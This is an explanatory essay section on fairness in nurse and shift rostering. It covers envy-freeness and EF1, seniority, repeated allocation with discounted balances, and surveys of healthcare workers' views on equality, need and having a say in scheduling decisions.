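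| Ward and contracts | Spread with the old objective | Spread with the new objective | Change in total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, identical | 19.2% | 7.4% | −12.2% |
| Emergency, individual | 19.1% | 8.4% | −22.3% |
| Geriatrics, identical | 32.2% | 16.1% | +30.8% |
| Geriatrics, individual | 52.5% | 27.7% | +29.8% |
| Psychiatry, identical | 16.0% | 10.8% | −1.7% |
| Psychiatry, individual | 35.4% | 29.2% | −2.6% |
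| Reception, identical | 55.2% | 35.9% | +28.3% |
| Reception, individual | 60.4% | 38.7% | +6.5% |

The spread fell in all eight cases. The total penalty rose in four and fell in four, but it couldn't have fallen if the search for the lowest total had succeeded. The researchers used a heuristic, a search method that doesn't guarantee the best answer, and stopped it after ten minutes. On the emergency wards, it must have missed much better rosters when it was minimising the total. The increases are therefore also an unreliable measure of how much fairness raises the penalty, because they partly reflect the luck of the search. Smet and colleagues call the results preliminary. Martin and colleagues cite work led by Smet as showing that fairer rosters generally come with more constraint violations.

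A much larger test supports the narrower point about spread. In *A Heuristic Algorithm For Nurse Scheduling With Balanced Preference Satisfaction*, Constantino, de Melo and colleagues ran two versions of one algorithm on 248,640 benchmark problems. The gap between the best-served and worst-served nurse was smaller on average when the algorithm minimised the worst-served nurse's dissatisfaction than when it minimised total dissatisfaction.

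### Envy

The rules so far use only the score each nurse gives her own shifts. Envy also depends on how she would score her colleagues' shifts. A roster is envy-free if every nurse scores her own shifts at least as high as she would score any colleague's. Formally, vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xₖ) for every pair of nurses i and k, where Xᵢ is the set of shifts nurse i works and vᵢ is how she scores shifts. Both scores come from the same nurse, so nobody has to compare Joan's points with Ana's.

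Judging rosters by envy can therefore give different results from the other measures. Roster C gives everyone 6, but Joan may score Ana's shifts at 8 and envy her. Roster A looks terrible for Joan, but Ana's 10 may come from night shifts that Joan would hate. If Joan would score both colleagues' shifts below 2, she envies neither of them.

Exact envy-freeness is often impossible. When Ana and Ruth both want the same Saturday off, the ward could avoid envy by giving it to both or to neither. Giving it to both would break the hard staffing minimum, and giving it to neither isn't Pareto efficient. So one of them will get the Saturday off, and the other may envy her.

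Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) allows Ruth to envy Ana only if a small change would end the envy. For things people want, the change is removing one item from Ana's share. For chores, it is removing one chore from Ruth's own share. If all night shifts are equally unpleasant, no two nurses' counts can differ by more than one, a rule many wards would recognise. EF1 is weaker when one shift is much worse than the rest. A roster that gives Joan the only Christmas night and gives nobody else any extra work still passes, because her envy would vanish without that one shift.

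When anyone can take any item, an EF1 division always exists for both goods and chores. For goods, the division that maximises Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient, provided that each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it. That is a strong argument for Nash welfare, but it doesn't carry over to unwanted shifts. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025) notes that nobody knows how to get the same guarantee for chores by maximising Nash welfare, and that most results for chores use market-style prices instead.

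### When hard constraints get in the way

A roster can't give people just any combination of shifts, because nobody can work two at once. In *Fair Interval Scheduling of Indivisible Chores*, Equbal, Gurjar and colleagues (2024) give an example in which two people must cover four chores, or shifts, each of which overlaps the next. Both people put the burden of the first and third shifts at 1 point each, and of the second and fourth at 3 each. The only way to cover all four is to give one person the first and third and the other the second and fourth, so their burdens are 2 and 6. Even without one of the heavier shifts, the second person would still have a burden of 3, which is more than 2, so no roster that covers every shift is EF1.

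Rest rules make such conflicts more common. If nurses need 11 hours between shifts, a nurse who starts an eight-hour shift can't start another for 19 hours, so many more pairs of shifts conflict. Taking turns to pick doesn't solve the problem. Equbal and colleagues show that one early choice can block a person's later ones, so that she falls further behind in every round.

They do prove that for two people there is always an EF1 schedule to which nobody could add another unassigned shift without a clash. The simplest version of the proof covers shifts that each overlap only the one before and the one after. It starts by giving one person the odd-numbered shifts and the other the even-numbered ones. It then changes this schedule in small steps until the two have exchanged all their shifts. In each step, each person gains at most one shift and loses at most one. Ana can't envy Ruth both at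 the start and after the exchange, since she would then prefer each set of shifts to the other. If she envies Ruth at one of those points, her envy must begin or end at some step. The schedule just before or just after that step is EF1, either as it stands or with the two people swapped. But such a schedule may leave shifts uncovered, which a ward usually can't accept.

In *Fair Division Meets Scheduling*, Borst, Shahkarami and Vaish (2026) work out how many jobs a scheduler may have to give up to make a schedule fair. All jobs count equally and the workers are interchangeable, so EF1 again means that job counts differ by at most one. They prove that an EF1 schedule can always keep at least two thirds as many jobs as the best schedule without a fairness rule. They also prove that no larger fraction can be guaranteed for every number of workers.

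Their example for four workers has seven short jobs, one after another, and three long jobs that each last as long as all the short ones together. Without EF1, three workers can take a long job each while the fourth does the seven short ones, which completes all ten. A worker who takes a long job has time for nothing else, so EF1 then limits the other three to two jobs each, for a total of at most seven. If nobody takes a long job, only the seven short ones can be done. EF1 therefore reduces the number of completed jobs from ten to at most seven, and with more workers the loss approaches a third.

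To prove the guarantee, Borst and colleagues start from the best schedule and pair a worker who has many jobs with one who has few. They choose a moment in the day and swap everything the two workers do after it. A suitable moment always exists, and each swap removes at most one job from the schedule.

The loss can be greater when jobs arrive one at a time and the scheduler doesn't know what is coming. For any method that doesn't use randomness, there is a worst case where the best schedule without a fairness rule includes 2 − 1/m times as many jobs as that method does, where m is the number of workers. For four workers, that is 1.75 times as many. Borst and colleagues found a method that never does worse than this. On 33 records of jobs from computing clusters with up to 300 machines, the ratio never went above 1.306.

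These results fit a delivery platform, which can turn orders away, better than a hospital ward, which can't leave a night shift empty. Fairness also depends on whether we count jobs or hours. In the example with ten jobs, the schedule that breaks EF1 keeps all four workers busy for the same length of time. It is unfair to workers paid per job, but those paid by the hour would have no complaint about their pay.

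### Fairness between groups

Every measure so far compares individuals. A hospital may also want to know whether one group of staff, such as nurses who trained abroad, gets more unwanted shifts than another. Equality between groups doesn't guarantee equality between individuals, or vice versa. If the two nurses in one group work 6 and 0 unwanted nights, and the two in another work 3 each, the groups have the same average but one nurse works twice that average. Now suppose all ten nurses who trained abroad work 4 unwanted nights and all ten who trained locally work 3. No two people differ by more than one night, so the roster is EF1 if all those nights are equally bad. But the nurses who trained abroad work a third more unwanted nights than the others, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

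AI fairness researchers often use such group comparisons to check decisions on loans or job interviews. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, discuss several versions. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group, while equalized odds, as they define it, requires the same rate among the qualified members of each group. The two can conflict. On a ward, for example, each group may work the same number of nights per nurse but a different number per nurse qualified to run a night shift.

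Chen and colleagues' main criticism is that these measures count decisions and ignore their effects. An extra night may be a nuisance to one nurse and leave another without childcare. When they chose the selections that maximise alpha fairness instead, the result sometimes matched demographic parity but often didn't. In one of their scenarios, a loan would harm a third of a disadvantaged group, because people who can't repay may lose their homes. However much weight is put on fairness, the formula approves loans for no more than about two thirds of that group. Equal approval rates of 80% would look fairer but do more harm. Still, equal rates are easy to check, whereas measuring effects requires knowing what each decision does to each person. A ward has good reason to investigate a gap in the rates, but exactly equal rates are a poor target.

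### Seniority

Seniority rules also divide staff into groups, but they are meant to treat the groups differently. Fuchs and colleagues illustrate this with six physicians and 18 night shifts. Equal treatment gives each physician three nights. A seniority rule might keep the number equal within each group but give the senior physicians none, the junior physicians four each and the residents five each.

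Seniority is a practical way to set the order of choice because anyone can check how long a person has worked at the hospital, and nobody can exaggerate it. Preference scores give people a reason to misstate their wishes, and Fuchs and colleagues found no comprehensive study of how badly this affects scheduling systems. When seniority only sets the order of choice, the planner also doesn't have to compare one person's scores with another's, as the sum and maximin require. A clear order leaves less room for favouritism too. Systems without a formal order may favour experienced staff anyway. Smet and colleagues describe an auction in which nurses bid points for shifts, and warn that experienced nurses can easily exploit it to win every time.

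There is also a moral case for giving senior nurses priority. Long service is a contribution, and the hospital may owe them something for it. Today's junior nurses will be senior one day, so over a whole career each person gets worse shifts early on and better ones later.

That last argument works only for people who stay. Smet and Vanden Berghe point to high resignation rates among nurses, and a nurse who leaves after three years has worked the bad shifts without getting the reward. Even those who stay may wait a long time if the ward stops hiring, because nobody joins below them. Seniority can also preserve old inequalities between groups. If a hospital hired few foreign-trained nurses until recently, they will be at the bottom of the list and get the worst shifts, even though the rule doesn't take into account where anyone trained.

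Letting nurses choose in order of seniority also ignores how much anyone loses. If Ana is the most senior of the three nurses, she picks roster A and Joan gets 2. If Joan is the most senior, she picks C and everyone gets 6. The shifts and the nurses' scores for each roster are the same in both cases, and only their hire dates differ. Constantino and colleagues consider it fairer to weigh all the nurses' preferences at once than to let them choose in a hierarchical order, but they don't test this claim. Rotating the order each month would spread the advantage, but it wouldn't make any single roster fairer.

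A ward can keep seniority but limit the damage by setting a floor on each nurse's points. Glampedakis (2016), in *Fairness in Nurse Rostering Problem*, borrowed a similar idea from poverty research and tested objectives with a line below which a nurse counts as short of resources. In the example, a floor of 5 points rules out A and D. If Ana then chooses first, she takes B, which gives her 3 points fewer than A and Joan 3 more. To choose the floor, the ward must again assume that 5 points mean much the same to each nurse. A floor of 6 would leave only roster C, so seniority would no longer affect the choice.

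## Can an unfair week be made up later?

A ward can test each roster for fairness on its own, or it can add up what each nurse has worked over several rosters and test the totals. If Ana has the only free Saturday in one roster and Ruth has it in the next, neither roster is envy-free on its own, but the two together are.

If nobody envies anyone in any single month, nobody envies anyone over the whole year, as long as a nurse's score for a set of shifts is the sum of her scores for each shift. This isn't true of EF1, which allows a difference of one item. Suppose Ruth works five equally unpleasant nights every month and Ana works four. Each month's roster is EF1, but by the end of the year Ruth has worked 12 more nights than Ana.

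Software that plans one month at a time can let such gaps build up. Gross, Brunner and Blobner (2018) point out in *Hospital physicians can't get no long-term satisfaction* that it may turn down the same physicians' wishes again and again because that gives the best roster each month. They gave every physician a running satisfaction score, which the software used to decide whose wishes to grant next. On 24 months of data from a German university hospital, and on further data generated from it, this evened out satisfaction among comparable physicians, provided the software updated the score in the right way. It helped most where wishes conflicted most often. The score is calculated from the rosters, so it doesn't show whether the physicians felt better treated.

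### What taking turns costs

*Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the same people divide the same items repeatedly. One of its examples has two people and two items. Suppose the people are two nurses, Ana and Ruth, and the items are a free Friday and a free Saturday each week. A nurse can get both, one or neither. Ana scores Friday at 4 and Saturday at 5, while Ruth scores them at 3 and 9.

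The total is highest if Ana gets every Friday and Ruth every Saturday. That gives 4 + 9 = 13 points a week, or 26 over two weeks. But Ana values her two Fridays at 8 points and Ruth's two Saturdays at 10, so she envies Ruth. If they swap in the second week, each gets one Friday and one Saturday. Ana then has 9 points and Ruth has 12, and neither envies the other because their shares are identical. The total falls to 21. No other division of the two weeks is envy-free, so avoiding envy means losing 5 points.

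Planning further ahead reduces the points lost to keeping a schedule fair. Over four weeks, strict turns give Ana 18 points and Ruth 24. Suppose Ana instead takes all four Fridays and one Saturday, and Ruth takes the other three Saturdays. Ana then gets 21 points and Ruth 27, and neither envies the other. Strict turns were therefore not Pareto efficient over the four weeks, even though changing any single week would have hurt one of them. Over ten weeks, one Saturday is still enough to prevent envy, because Ana only slightly prefers Saturdays to Fridays.

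| Weeks | Highest total | Total with strict turns | Highest total without envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 52 | 42 | 48 |
| 10 | 130 | 105 | 126 |

Igarashi and colleagues work out how far this goes in general:

- For two people and an even number of rounds, there is always a sequence that is both envy-free and Pareto efficient overall.
- For more people, passing the shares around in a circle removes all envy if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people. But the result may be inefficient, and sometimes no sequence is both envy-free and efficient.
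- With the same number of rounds, there is always an efficient sequence that is proportional, meaning that each of n people gets at least 1/n of what all the items together are worth to her.
- If the number of rounds isn't a multiple of the number of people, even a proportional sequence may not exist.
- If the planner can choose the number of rounds to suit the scores, some number allows a sequence that is envy-free and efficient for any number of people.

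A case with three nurses and three weeks shows why envy-freeness and efficiency can conflict. Ana and Ruth both score Friday at 1 and Saturday at 2, while Joan scores both days at 1. The only way to avoid envy is to give each nurse one Friday and one Saturday, which is worth 3 to Ana, 3 to Ruth and 2 to Joan. If Joan then trades her Saturday for Ana's Friday, Ana has 4 points and nobody has lost any. But Ruth, who still has 3, now envies Ana.

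A ward might also want to limit how unfair any single week can be. For two people and two rounds, Igarashi and colleagues show that each round can be EF1 while the overall allocation is envy-free and efficient. With more than two rounds, these three requirements can conflict. The results assume that the people, the items and everyone's scores stay the same in every round. They also assume that anyone can take any combination of items, which a ward's rest rules don't allow.

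### When everyone does the same work

Rail and bus companies often use rosters in which everyone works through the same cycle of duties, each person a week behind the next. This makes the work equal over time, but it can take more staff. In *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025), van Lieshout and van Rossum prove that it never takes more than one extra worker.

Covering every duty takes at least L workers, where L is the largest number of duties in progress at any moment of the week. L workers are always enough if it doesn't matter who does what. Suppose a hospital has two on-call phones. The first changes hands on Mondays and Fridays, and the second on Wednesdays and Saturdays. Ana and Ruth can cover both, but they can never swap phones, because whenever one of them is between duties, the other is in the middle of one. If Joan joins them, they can follow a three-week cycle. Each holds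 the first phone for a week, is free from Monday to Wednesday, holds the second phone for a week, and is then free until Monday.

To see why one extra worker is always enough, suppose the cycle always gives a worker the next duty to start that she hasn't done yet. The cycle needs as many workers as it lasts weeks. Suppose also that after L full weeks she still hasn't started a duty that begins at 8:00 on Tuesdays. She must have been busy at that time on each of the L Tuesdays, or she would have taken it, and each time with a different duty, since no duty appears twice in the cycle. Those L duties and the one she hasn't started are all in progress just after 8:00 on Tuesdays. That is impossible, because at most L duties are ever in progress at once. She therefore starts every duty within L weeks, and needs at most one more week to finish the last one and return to the beginning.

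Often no extra worker is needed. If two workers with separate cycles are ever free at the same moment, they can trade what they do next, which joins the two cycles into one. The extra worker is needed only when such trades can't join all the cycles, and irregular rotation doesn't help. One more person adds 50% to a team of two, but only 5% to a team of 20. The 5% compares well with the loss from requiring fairness within a single schedule, where Borst and colleagues found that EF1 could rule out up to a third of the jobs.

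The proof assumes workers are interchangeable and leaves out their preferences. A nurse who works half time, or isn't qualified for one of the duties, can't follow the common cycle. People also don't always want equal work. Over four weeks, Ana and Ruth were both better off when Ana had more Fridays and Ruth had more Saturdays.

### Staying fair along the way

Suppose six nurses rotate through six weekly duties, which they all rank in the same order. Each nurse moves one place down the ranking every week. After six weeks, each nurse has done every duty once. But after two weeks, the nurse who started at the top has had the two best duties, and the nurse who started fifth has had the two worst.

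In *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026) look for rotations that are as fair as possible after every round. Their strictest condition, full balance, requires that after any number of rounds t, each of the n people has had at least j items from the best jn/t, rounded up, for every j up to t. If six nurses rotate through six weekly duties, each must have had at least one of the top three after two weeks. After three weeks, each must have had at least one of the top two and at least two of the top four.

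Full balance always keeps every nurse close to a proportional share. If she could exchange one of her duties for a better one, she would have at least 1/n of the total value so far. This holds whatever the exact scores are, so nobody has to say how much better one duty is than another.

Fully balanced rotations exist for up to 11 people, but not for 12, and not for any number above 61. The reason they fail for 12 nurses is a matter of counting:

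1. After two weeks, everyone must have had one of the top six duties, so the two halves of the group swap places in week two.
2. After three weeks, everyone must have had one of the top four. Four nurses have had only the fifth or sixth duty as their better one, so they take all the top four places in week three.
3. After four weeks, everyone must have had one of the top three and at least two of the top six. The nurse who was fourth in week three still hasn't had a top-three duty. The six nurses in the bottom half that week have each had only one top-six duty.
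4. All seven of these nurses therefore need a top-six duty in week four, but there are only six.

A weaker condition can always be met, which is that after t rounds everyone has had at least one of the best n/t (rounded up) items. The items can also be places in the order in which nurses choose shifts. A ward could then rotate this order, which seniority normally fixes, and the nurses wouldn't have to agree on which shifts are best.

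Planning several periods together can also be much harder to compute. In *New Complexity Results for Fair Repetitive Scheduling*, Koren, Pinedo and Shabtay (2026) consider a machine that serves every client once a day, and try to minimize the worst-served client's total over all the days. If the total is waiting time, one day is easy, because putting the longest job last is enough. Two days are already NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly and most computer scientists expect that none exists. If the total is the time each client's job finishes, two days are easy and three are NP-hard.

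Suppose two patients each need 50 minutes on the same machine on both days, several others have short sessions that add up to 20 minutes each day, and nobody may wait more than 80 minutes over the two days. The two patients with long sessions must swap order on the second day, or one would wait behind the other twice, for at least 100 minutes. Nobody with a short session can go after both of them on either day, because they would also wait at least 100 minutes. Each patient with a long session therefore waits 70 minutes on the day she goes last, and can wait at most 10 minutes on the other day. Everyone with a short session must also go before both long sessions on at least one day, or they would wait behind a long session twice. The short sessions therefore have to split into two groups of exactly 10 minutes each. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal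 sums is NP-hard.

This result concerns the worst case, and software may still handle a particular ward's rosters well. But it means a planner can't count on finding the fairest plan for several months by working out the best roster for each month separately.

### When later is too late

If a ward of 12 nurses needs three on Christmas Eve, it takes four years for everyone to work it once. Adams and Segal-Halevi compare such cases to handing out one diamond and many stones each round. Until everyone has had a diamond, those still waiting can reasonably say they have had less than their share. Extra stones may not make up for it, since we can know that one item is better than another without knowing by how much.

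Nurses may also refuse to count other days off as compensation. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, found in experiments that people sometimes judge fairness by one part of a payoff instead of the whole. A nurse who thinks this way would count Christmases and ignore the extra Fridays off she had in June. The experiments used small token payments and questions about tax, among other things, so they are only weak evidence of how nurses would react.

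As with seniority, a nurse who leaves before the promised better shifts arrive doesn't benefit from them. The delay may even make people more likely to leave, since Fuchs and colleagues identify excessive and uneven workloads as a significant source of the dissatisfaction that drives hospital staff away.

One way to take the waiting into account is to measure how long envy lasts as well as how large it is. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (Goldberg, Robinson and Teh, 2026) adds up the largest envy after each round. In a version of one of its examples with rounder numbers, ten small favours worth 10 points each come up one after another, followed by a large one worth 100. If Ana gets all the small ones and Ruth gets the large one, they end up even, but Ruth's envy first grows from 10 to 100, and the sum over all the rounds is 550. If they alternate the small favours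 and one of them then gets the large one, the sum is only 150, but the other ends up 100 points behind.

If Ruth might leave before the large favour arrives, alternating is safer for her. If both are going to stay for years, the sum gives too little weight to the 100-point gap at the end, because it stops counting after the last round. When the order of the items is fixed, it is also NP-hard to find the sequence with the lowest sum, or to get within any fixed factor of that sum.

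Some needs can't wait. If Ana has to work on the Saturday of her friend's wedding, a free Saturday next month won't make up for it. Models of repeated sharing don't account for this when they give an item the same value in every round. Even if Ana scores the wedding day at 9 and an ordinary Saturday at 3, three ordinary Saturdays off add up to the same score without making up for the missed wedding.

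Flexibility can help with things that don't have a fixed date. Choi and Li (2026) report in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* that a planner can't always keep the running totals EF1 after every round for three or more people, even knowing what is coming. But the planner always can if every round brings the same items and there is a window of at least n/2 rounds in which to hand each one out. Training days can move within such a window, but the ward needs a separate rule for urgent requests and fixed dates such as weddings, perhaps a few guaranteed days per nurse. It can then use the running totals for everything else.

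Rostering software already carries some information from one period to the next. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses the previous period's assignments to make sure physicians get their rest times and required free days. A record of who is owed what has to go back much further, and if the planner keeps it only in her head, it will be lost when she changes jobs.

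Keeping a full record of past benefits also causes problems. Suppose Ana has had ten Saturdays off in a row, and then Joan joins the ward. If the software always favours whoever has had fewer, Joan gets the next ten, although Ana took nothing from her. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose giving benefits less weight as they get older. Each week, the software multiplies a nurse's balance by a number γ between 0 and 1 and adds her score for the new week. The balance counts all weeks equally at γ = 1 and only the current week at γ = 0.

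Say a free Saturday counts as 1 and γ is 0.8. Ana's balance is then about 4.5 when Joan arrives, instead of 10, and Joan overtakes her after three Saturdays. Ana's balance could never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, however long she had been there. Kumar and Yeoh wanted this limit mainly because a growing record makes it hard for software to learn a fair policy, but they also cite research suggesting that people give less weight to distant events.

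How quickly past shifts should lose weight depends on what the ward is sharing out. If it updates the balances once a month with γ at 0.8, last year's Christmas has about 7% of its original weight by the next one, so the same nurse could easily have to work it again. A ward could let ordinary weekends lose weight this way but keep a separate, permanent count of the holidays each nurse has worked. New nurses would then need a fair starting point in that count, such as the ward average, or they would have to work every Christmas until they caught up.

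## What do shift workers themselves regard as fair?

Researchers chose the definitions of fairness behind most scheduling software, and the people who work the shifts may think differently. Uhde and colleagues asked healthcare workers directly. They distinguish three norms, each of which gives a different reason for deciding who gets the Saturday:

- **Equality** means dividing things evenly. Ruth should get the day because she has had almost no weekends off lately.
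- **Need** means giving something to whoever needs it most. Ana should get the day because of her friend's wedding.
- **Equity**, in the narrow sense used here, means rewarding what people have contributed. Either nurse could claim the day for always standing in for sick colleagues.

The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who proposed this division in 1975, argued that the right norm depends on a group's goal. Equity suits groups that aim for economic output, and allocation by need suits groups that aim for their members' welfare. A ward has both goals, so the theory doesn't predict which norm its staff will apply.

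Uhde and colleagues began by interviewing three nurses, aged 24, 29 and 57, from different wards of one retirement home. With no further context, all three preferred equality. One said that people get really upset when somebody has one weekend off and somebody else has three. But she judged particular cases by need. She had complained about a colleague who worked only mornings because of her children, then decided the arrangement was fair because people in that position need their jobs too. She also thought a doctor's appointment should come before a visit to the hairdresser. None of the three appealed to equity.

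### Eighteen conflicts over a day off

Three people can show that a way of thinking exists but are too few to show how common it is, so the researchers ran an online study with 51 healthcare workers. The participants first described in their own words what fairness meant to them.

| Norm in the answer | Fairness in general | Fairness in shift scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Equality only | 21 | 25 |
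| Need only | 9 | 11 |
| Both | 5 | 11 |
| Equity | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 16 | 4 |

The printed paper gives the first number as 26, but only 21 matches both the reported share (41% of 51) and the column total of 51. Including the people who named both norms, 26 mentioned equality when asked about fairness in general, and 36 when asked about scheduling.

Each participant then judged 18 short descriptions of conflicts like Ana and Ruth's, imagining themselves as one of the two people. The descriptions varied in who got the day and in the reason each person gave. The reasons were needs (a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding), equality claims (having had few wishes granted or few weekends off), and equity claims (constantly standing in for sick colleagues or having had exhausting shifts). Some participants saw only conflicts that the scheduling system decided, and the others saw only conflicts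 that the two colleagues decided together. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the process from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

| Reason | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Equity | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Participants found decisions fairest when they followed someone's need and least fair when they overrode one. On these averages, Ana should get the Saturday. Fairness judgments didn't differ significantly depending on whether the participant or the colleague got the day, so people don't seem to have called decisions fair just because they benefited.

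Every participant judged all three kinds of reason, so the ranking can't come from different people judging different norms. But it does depend on the examples, and there were only two for each norm. A wedding and a doctor's appointment are strong reasons, and a trip to the cinema might have been rated below Ruth's missing weekends. Both equity examples involved extra effort, so their low ratings are weak evidence about seniority, which rewards years of service. Some workers do think seniority should count. A manager in *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* (Holton, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2024) said established staff feel they are "owed" Friday evenings off and think it is the young people's turn to work them.

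The percentages are much less certain than the ranking. With 51 people, the share who name only equality in scheduling could plausibly be from 35% to 63%. Even that range assumes a random sample, but Uhde and colleagues recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and the interviewees' employer. Nearly all of them worked in Germany, and all worked in healthcare. Airline pilots who have spent their careers under a seniority system might answer differently.

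### A say in the decision

Organisational psychologists distinguish four kinds of workplace justice, a word they use interchangeably with fairness. Suppose Ruth doesn't get the Saturday:

- **Distributive justice** concerns the result. Was it fair for Ana to get the day?
- **Procedural justice** concerns how the decision was made. Did Ruth have a say?
- **Informational justice** concerns the explanation. Did Ruth get honest and sufficient reasons in time?
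- **Interpersonal justice** concerns how people treated her. Were they respectful?

Measures such as envy-freeness or the lowest score cover only the first kind, but the three interviewed nurses cared about all four. One objected to planners who "decide over my head". Another thought there would be less resentment if the planner openly explained why a wish hadn't worked out. She could also accept a colleague's refusal to swap shifts if he gave a reason, but after a flat "No, forget it" she would never swap with him again. The 17 nurses interviewed in Riyadh for *Work Allocation Justice in Saudi Nursing* similarly wanted open procedures and respect, as well as fair results, when their hospitals divided work.

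In the study of 51 workers, decisions that the two colleagues made together scored 4.84 for fairness, against 4.33 for decisions by the system. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic, F(1,49) = 3.31, gives a p-value of about 0.075. The comparison also favours joint decisions, because the descriptions said that the two colleagues had reached one, which real colleagues may not do. One participant pointed out that a decision by mutual agreement is logically fair.

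A later experiment avoided this problem by leaving the outcome open. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (*Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning*, 2022) randomly assigned 94 German-speaking healthcare workers to one of two processes. In one, staff tried to find a solution themselves and the software decided only if they failed, while in the other the software decided straight away. Participants rated the fairness of the process in four situations, again from 1 to 7.

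| Situation | Staff try first | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| A private appointment that could move to another day | 4.85 | 4.10 |
| A fixed appointment, where staff from other wards might help | 4.85 | 3.59 |
| Christmas Eve, which a team can settle with an informal rule | 5.51 | 4.15 |
| A company outing that clashes with the holiday season | 4.49 | 4.44 |
| Average | 4.92 | 4.07 |

The overall difference was significant this time, but only the second and third situations showed a significant difference on their own. There was almost no difference in the fourth, where a solution for everyone was unlikely.

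This suggests that workers value negotiation largely because it can lead to better solutions. Software may have no record that dinner with an old friend could move to Thursday, or that a nurse wouldn't mind arriving at a party an hour late. A team can also agree that whoever works at Christmas gets New Year's Day off. But the stakes also differed, and one participant said that Christmas matters more than a company outing.

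Conflicts with no good solution may be rare. *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (2021) describes a scheduling system that researchers designed with healthcare workers. Staff entered the appointments that mattered to them and tried to settle clashes themselves. Uhde and colleagues report that staff usually found a solution that suited everyone, and that an unavoidable conflict came up about once in nine months.

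### Neutral software and human planners

Some nurses see it as an advantage that a computer has no personal ties to the team. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) reports on four focus groups with nurses, nursing aides and managers in German-speaking Switzerland. Participants hoped AI would be neutral, and one nurse said it helps "when decisions don't feel personal anymore". They still wanted a human to have the final say, because a computer can't feel how someone is really doing.

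*Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) counts opinions from the same four groups, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Of 21 participants, 18 stressed fairness and a say in scheduling, 13 saw potential in AI and 8 had concerns about it. None had used an AI scheduling system, so their views on AI are expectations. The counts are also rough because a few confident speakers can steer a group discussion.

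Neutral software can still apply an unfair rule. Gerlach and colleagues give the example of letting somebody work only on Mondays and Tuesdays, which may be fair or unfair depending on the circumstances. Holton and colleagues cite a review of 46 health service roster policies, all of which included fairness as an aim without defining it. Software can't apply such an aim until someone defines it, as Toronto's care homes had to do with their seniority rules.

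Staff and managers can also disagree about how fair the current system is. Holton and colleagues surveyed 688 nurses and midwives, about 95% of those invited, on 14 wards across three health services in Victoria, Australia. On average, staff rated the fairness of redeployment on their ward (being sent to work in another area, often at the last minute) at 34.6 out of 100, while the 14 unit managers rated it at 72.5. Staff also found swapping shifts much harder than managers thought it was (46.5 against 70.9, where 100 is very easy). Three health services can't represent every hospital, but these gaps are a good reason not to rely on managers' views alone.

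In *Scheduling Is Everything*, Stimpfel, Leep-Lazar and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten staff nurses and six managers at one American medical centre. Nurses were more satisfied, and more willing to cooperate, when they could see the schedule and how the process worked. On one unit, the nurses who made the schedule marked each change to a colleague's requested shifts in red, so everyone could see how many changes each colleague had been given. They tried to make no more than two changes per colleague.

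Some complaints were about shifts going to people who didn't want them when others did. One nurse kept asking not to work three 12-hour shifts in a row but got them anyway, while colleagues who wanted three in a row sometimes didn't get them. A swap might have helped both sides, but the nurse took the roster as a sign that the schedulers didn't care enough to grant her request. Like the Swiss focus groups, these interviews show what can go wrong and why it matters to people, but not how often it happens. People with strong feelings about their schedules may also have been more likely to volunteer.

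### Deciding by need without giving up privacy

Deciding by need requires knowing what people need. Uhde and colleagues compare a nurse who wants to look after her child with one who wants to go to a concert. The child may seem more important, but less so if the other parent is at home, or if the concert is a date with someone the second nurse hopes to start a family with. Software would need all this information, and someone would still have to decide how much each fact should count.

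People may not want to share their reasons for needing time off. The nurse who wanted planners to explain their decisions also said she didn't want to tell everybody why she needed to swap a shift. These wishes conflict when a planner refuses one nurse's request because another nurse has a medical appointment. Health needs are among the strongest and most private reasons for a day off. One nurse in the American study couldn't fit in a doctor's appointment for four months, and eventually she practically begged her manager to let her leave early.

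Uhde and colleagues suggest that software detect the conflict and show the legal solutions, then leave the two colleagues to talk. They could reveal their reasons step by step, in private if they wish, and stop once they agree. This keeps sensitive details out of the software and away from the rest of the team, but it works best between people who trust each other. The interviewed nurses said that colleagues are more willing to swap with someone they like, so an unpopular nurse could fail to get a swap even when she badly needs one. People can also exaggerate their needs. If the two can't agree, Uhde and colleagues suggest drawing lots, giving priority to whoever has won fewer past conflicts, or rewarding flexibility.

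Another option is to give everyone a few protected days without asking for reasons. Some of the American nurses could mark days when they were unavailable, and one said her unit approved about 90% of these. Participants in Holton and colleagues' workshops proposed guaranteeing everyone a certain share of their requests. If every nurse had two protected days a month to use when she needed them most, Ana could take one for the wedding without telling anyone about it.

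Such a system can't guarantee everyone Christmas off, and the same allowance won't be enough for everyone. A single parent or a nurse having regular medical treatment might use up her two days in the first week. She would then have to explain why she needed more, so people with the greatest needs would have less privacy than their colleagues.

### Staff without children

Coworkers told the youngest of Uhde and colleagues' interviewees that she was still young, had no other obligations and could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row. She said it made her feel like a robot. She objected to people assuming she was always available, not to the number of shifts she had. Researchers use the term "family backlash" for the extra pressure to fill gaps that staff without children can face when employers make allowances for family life.

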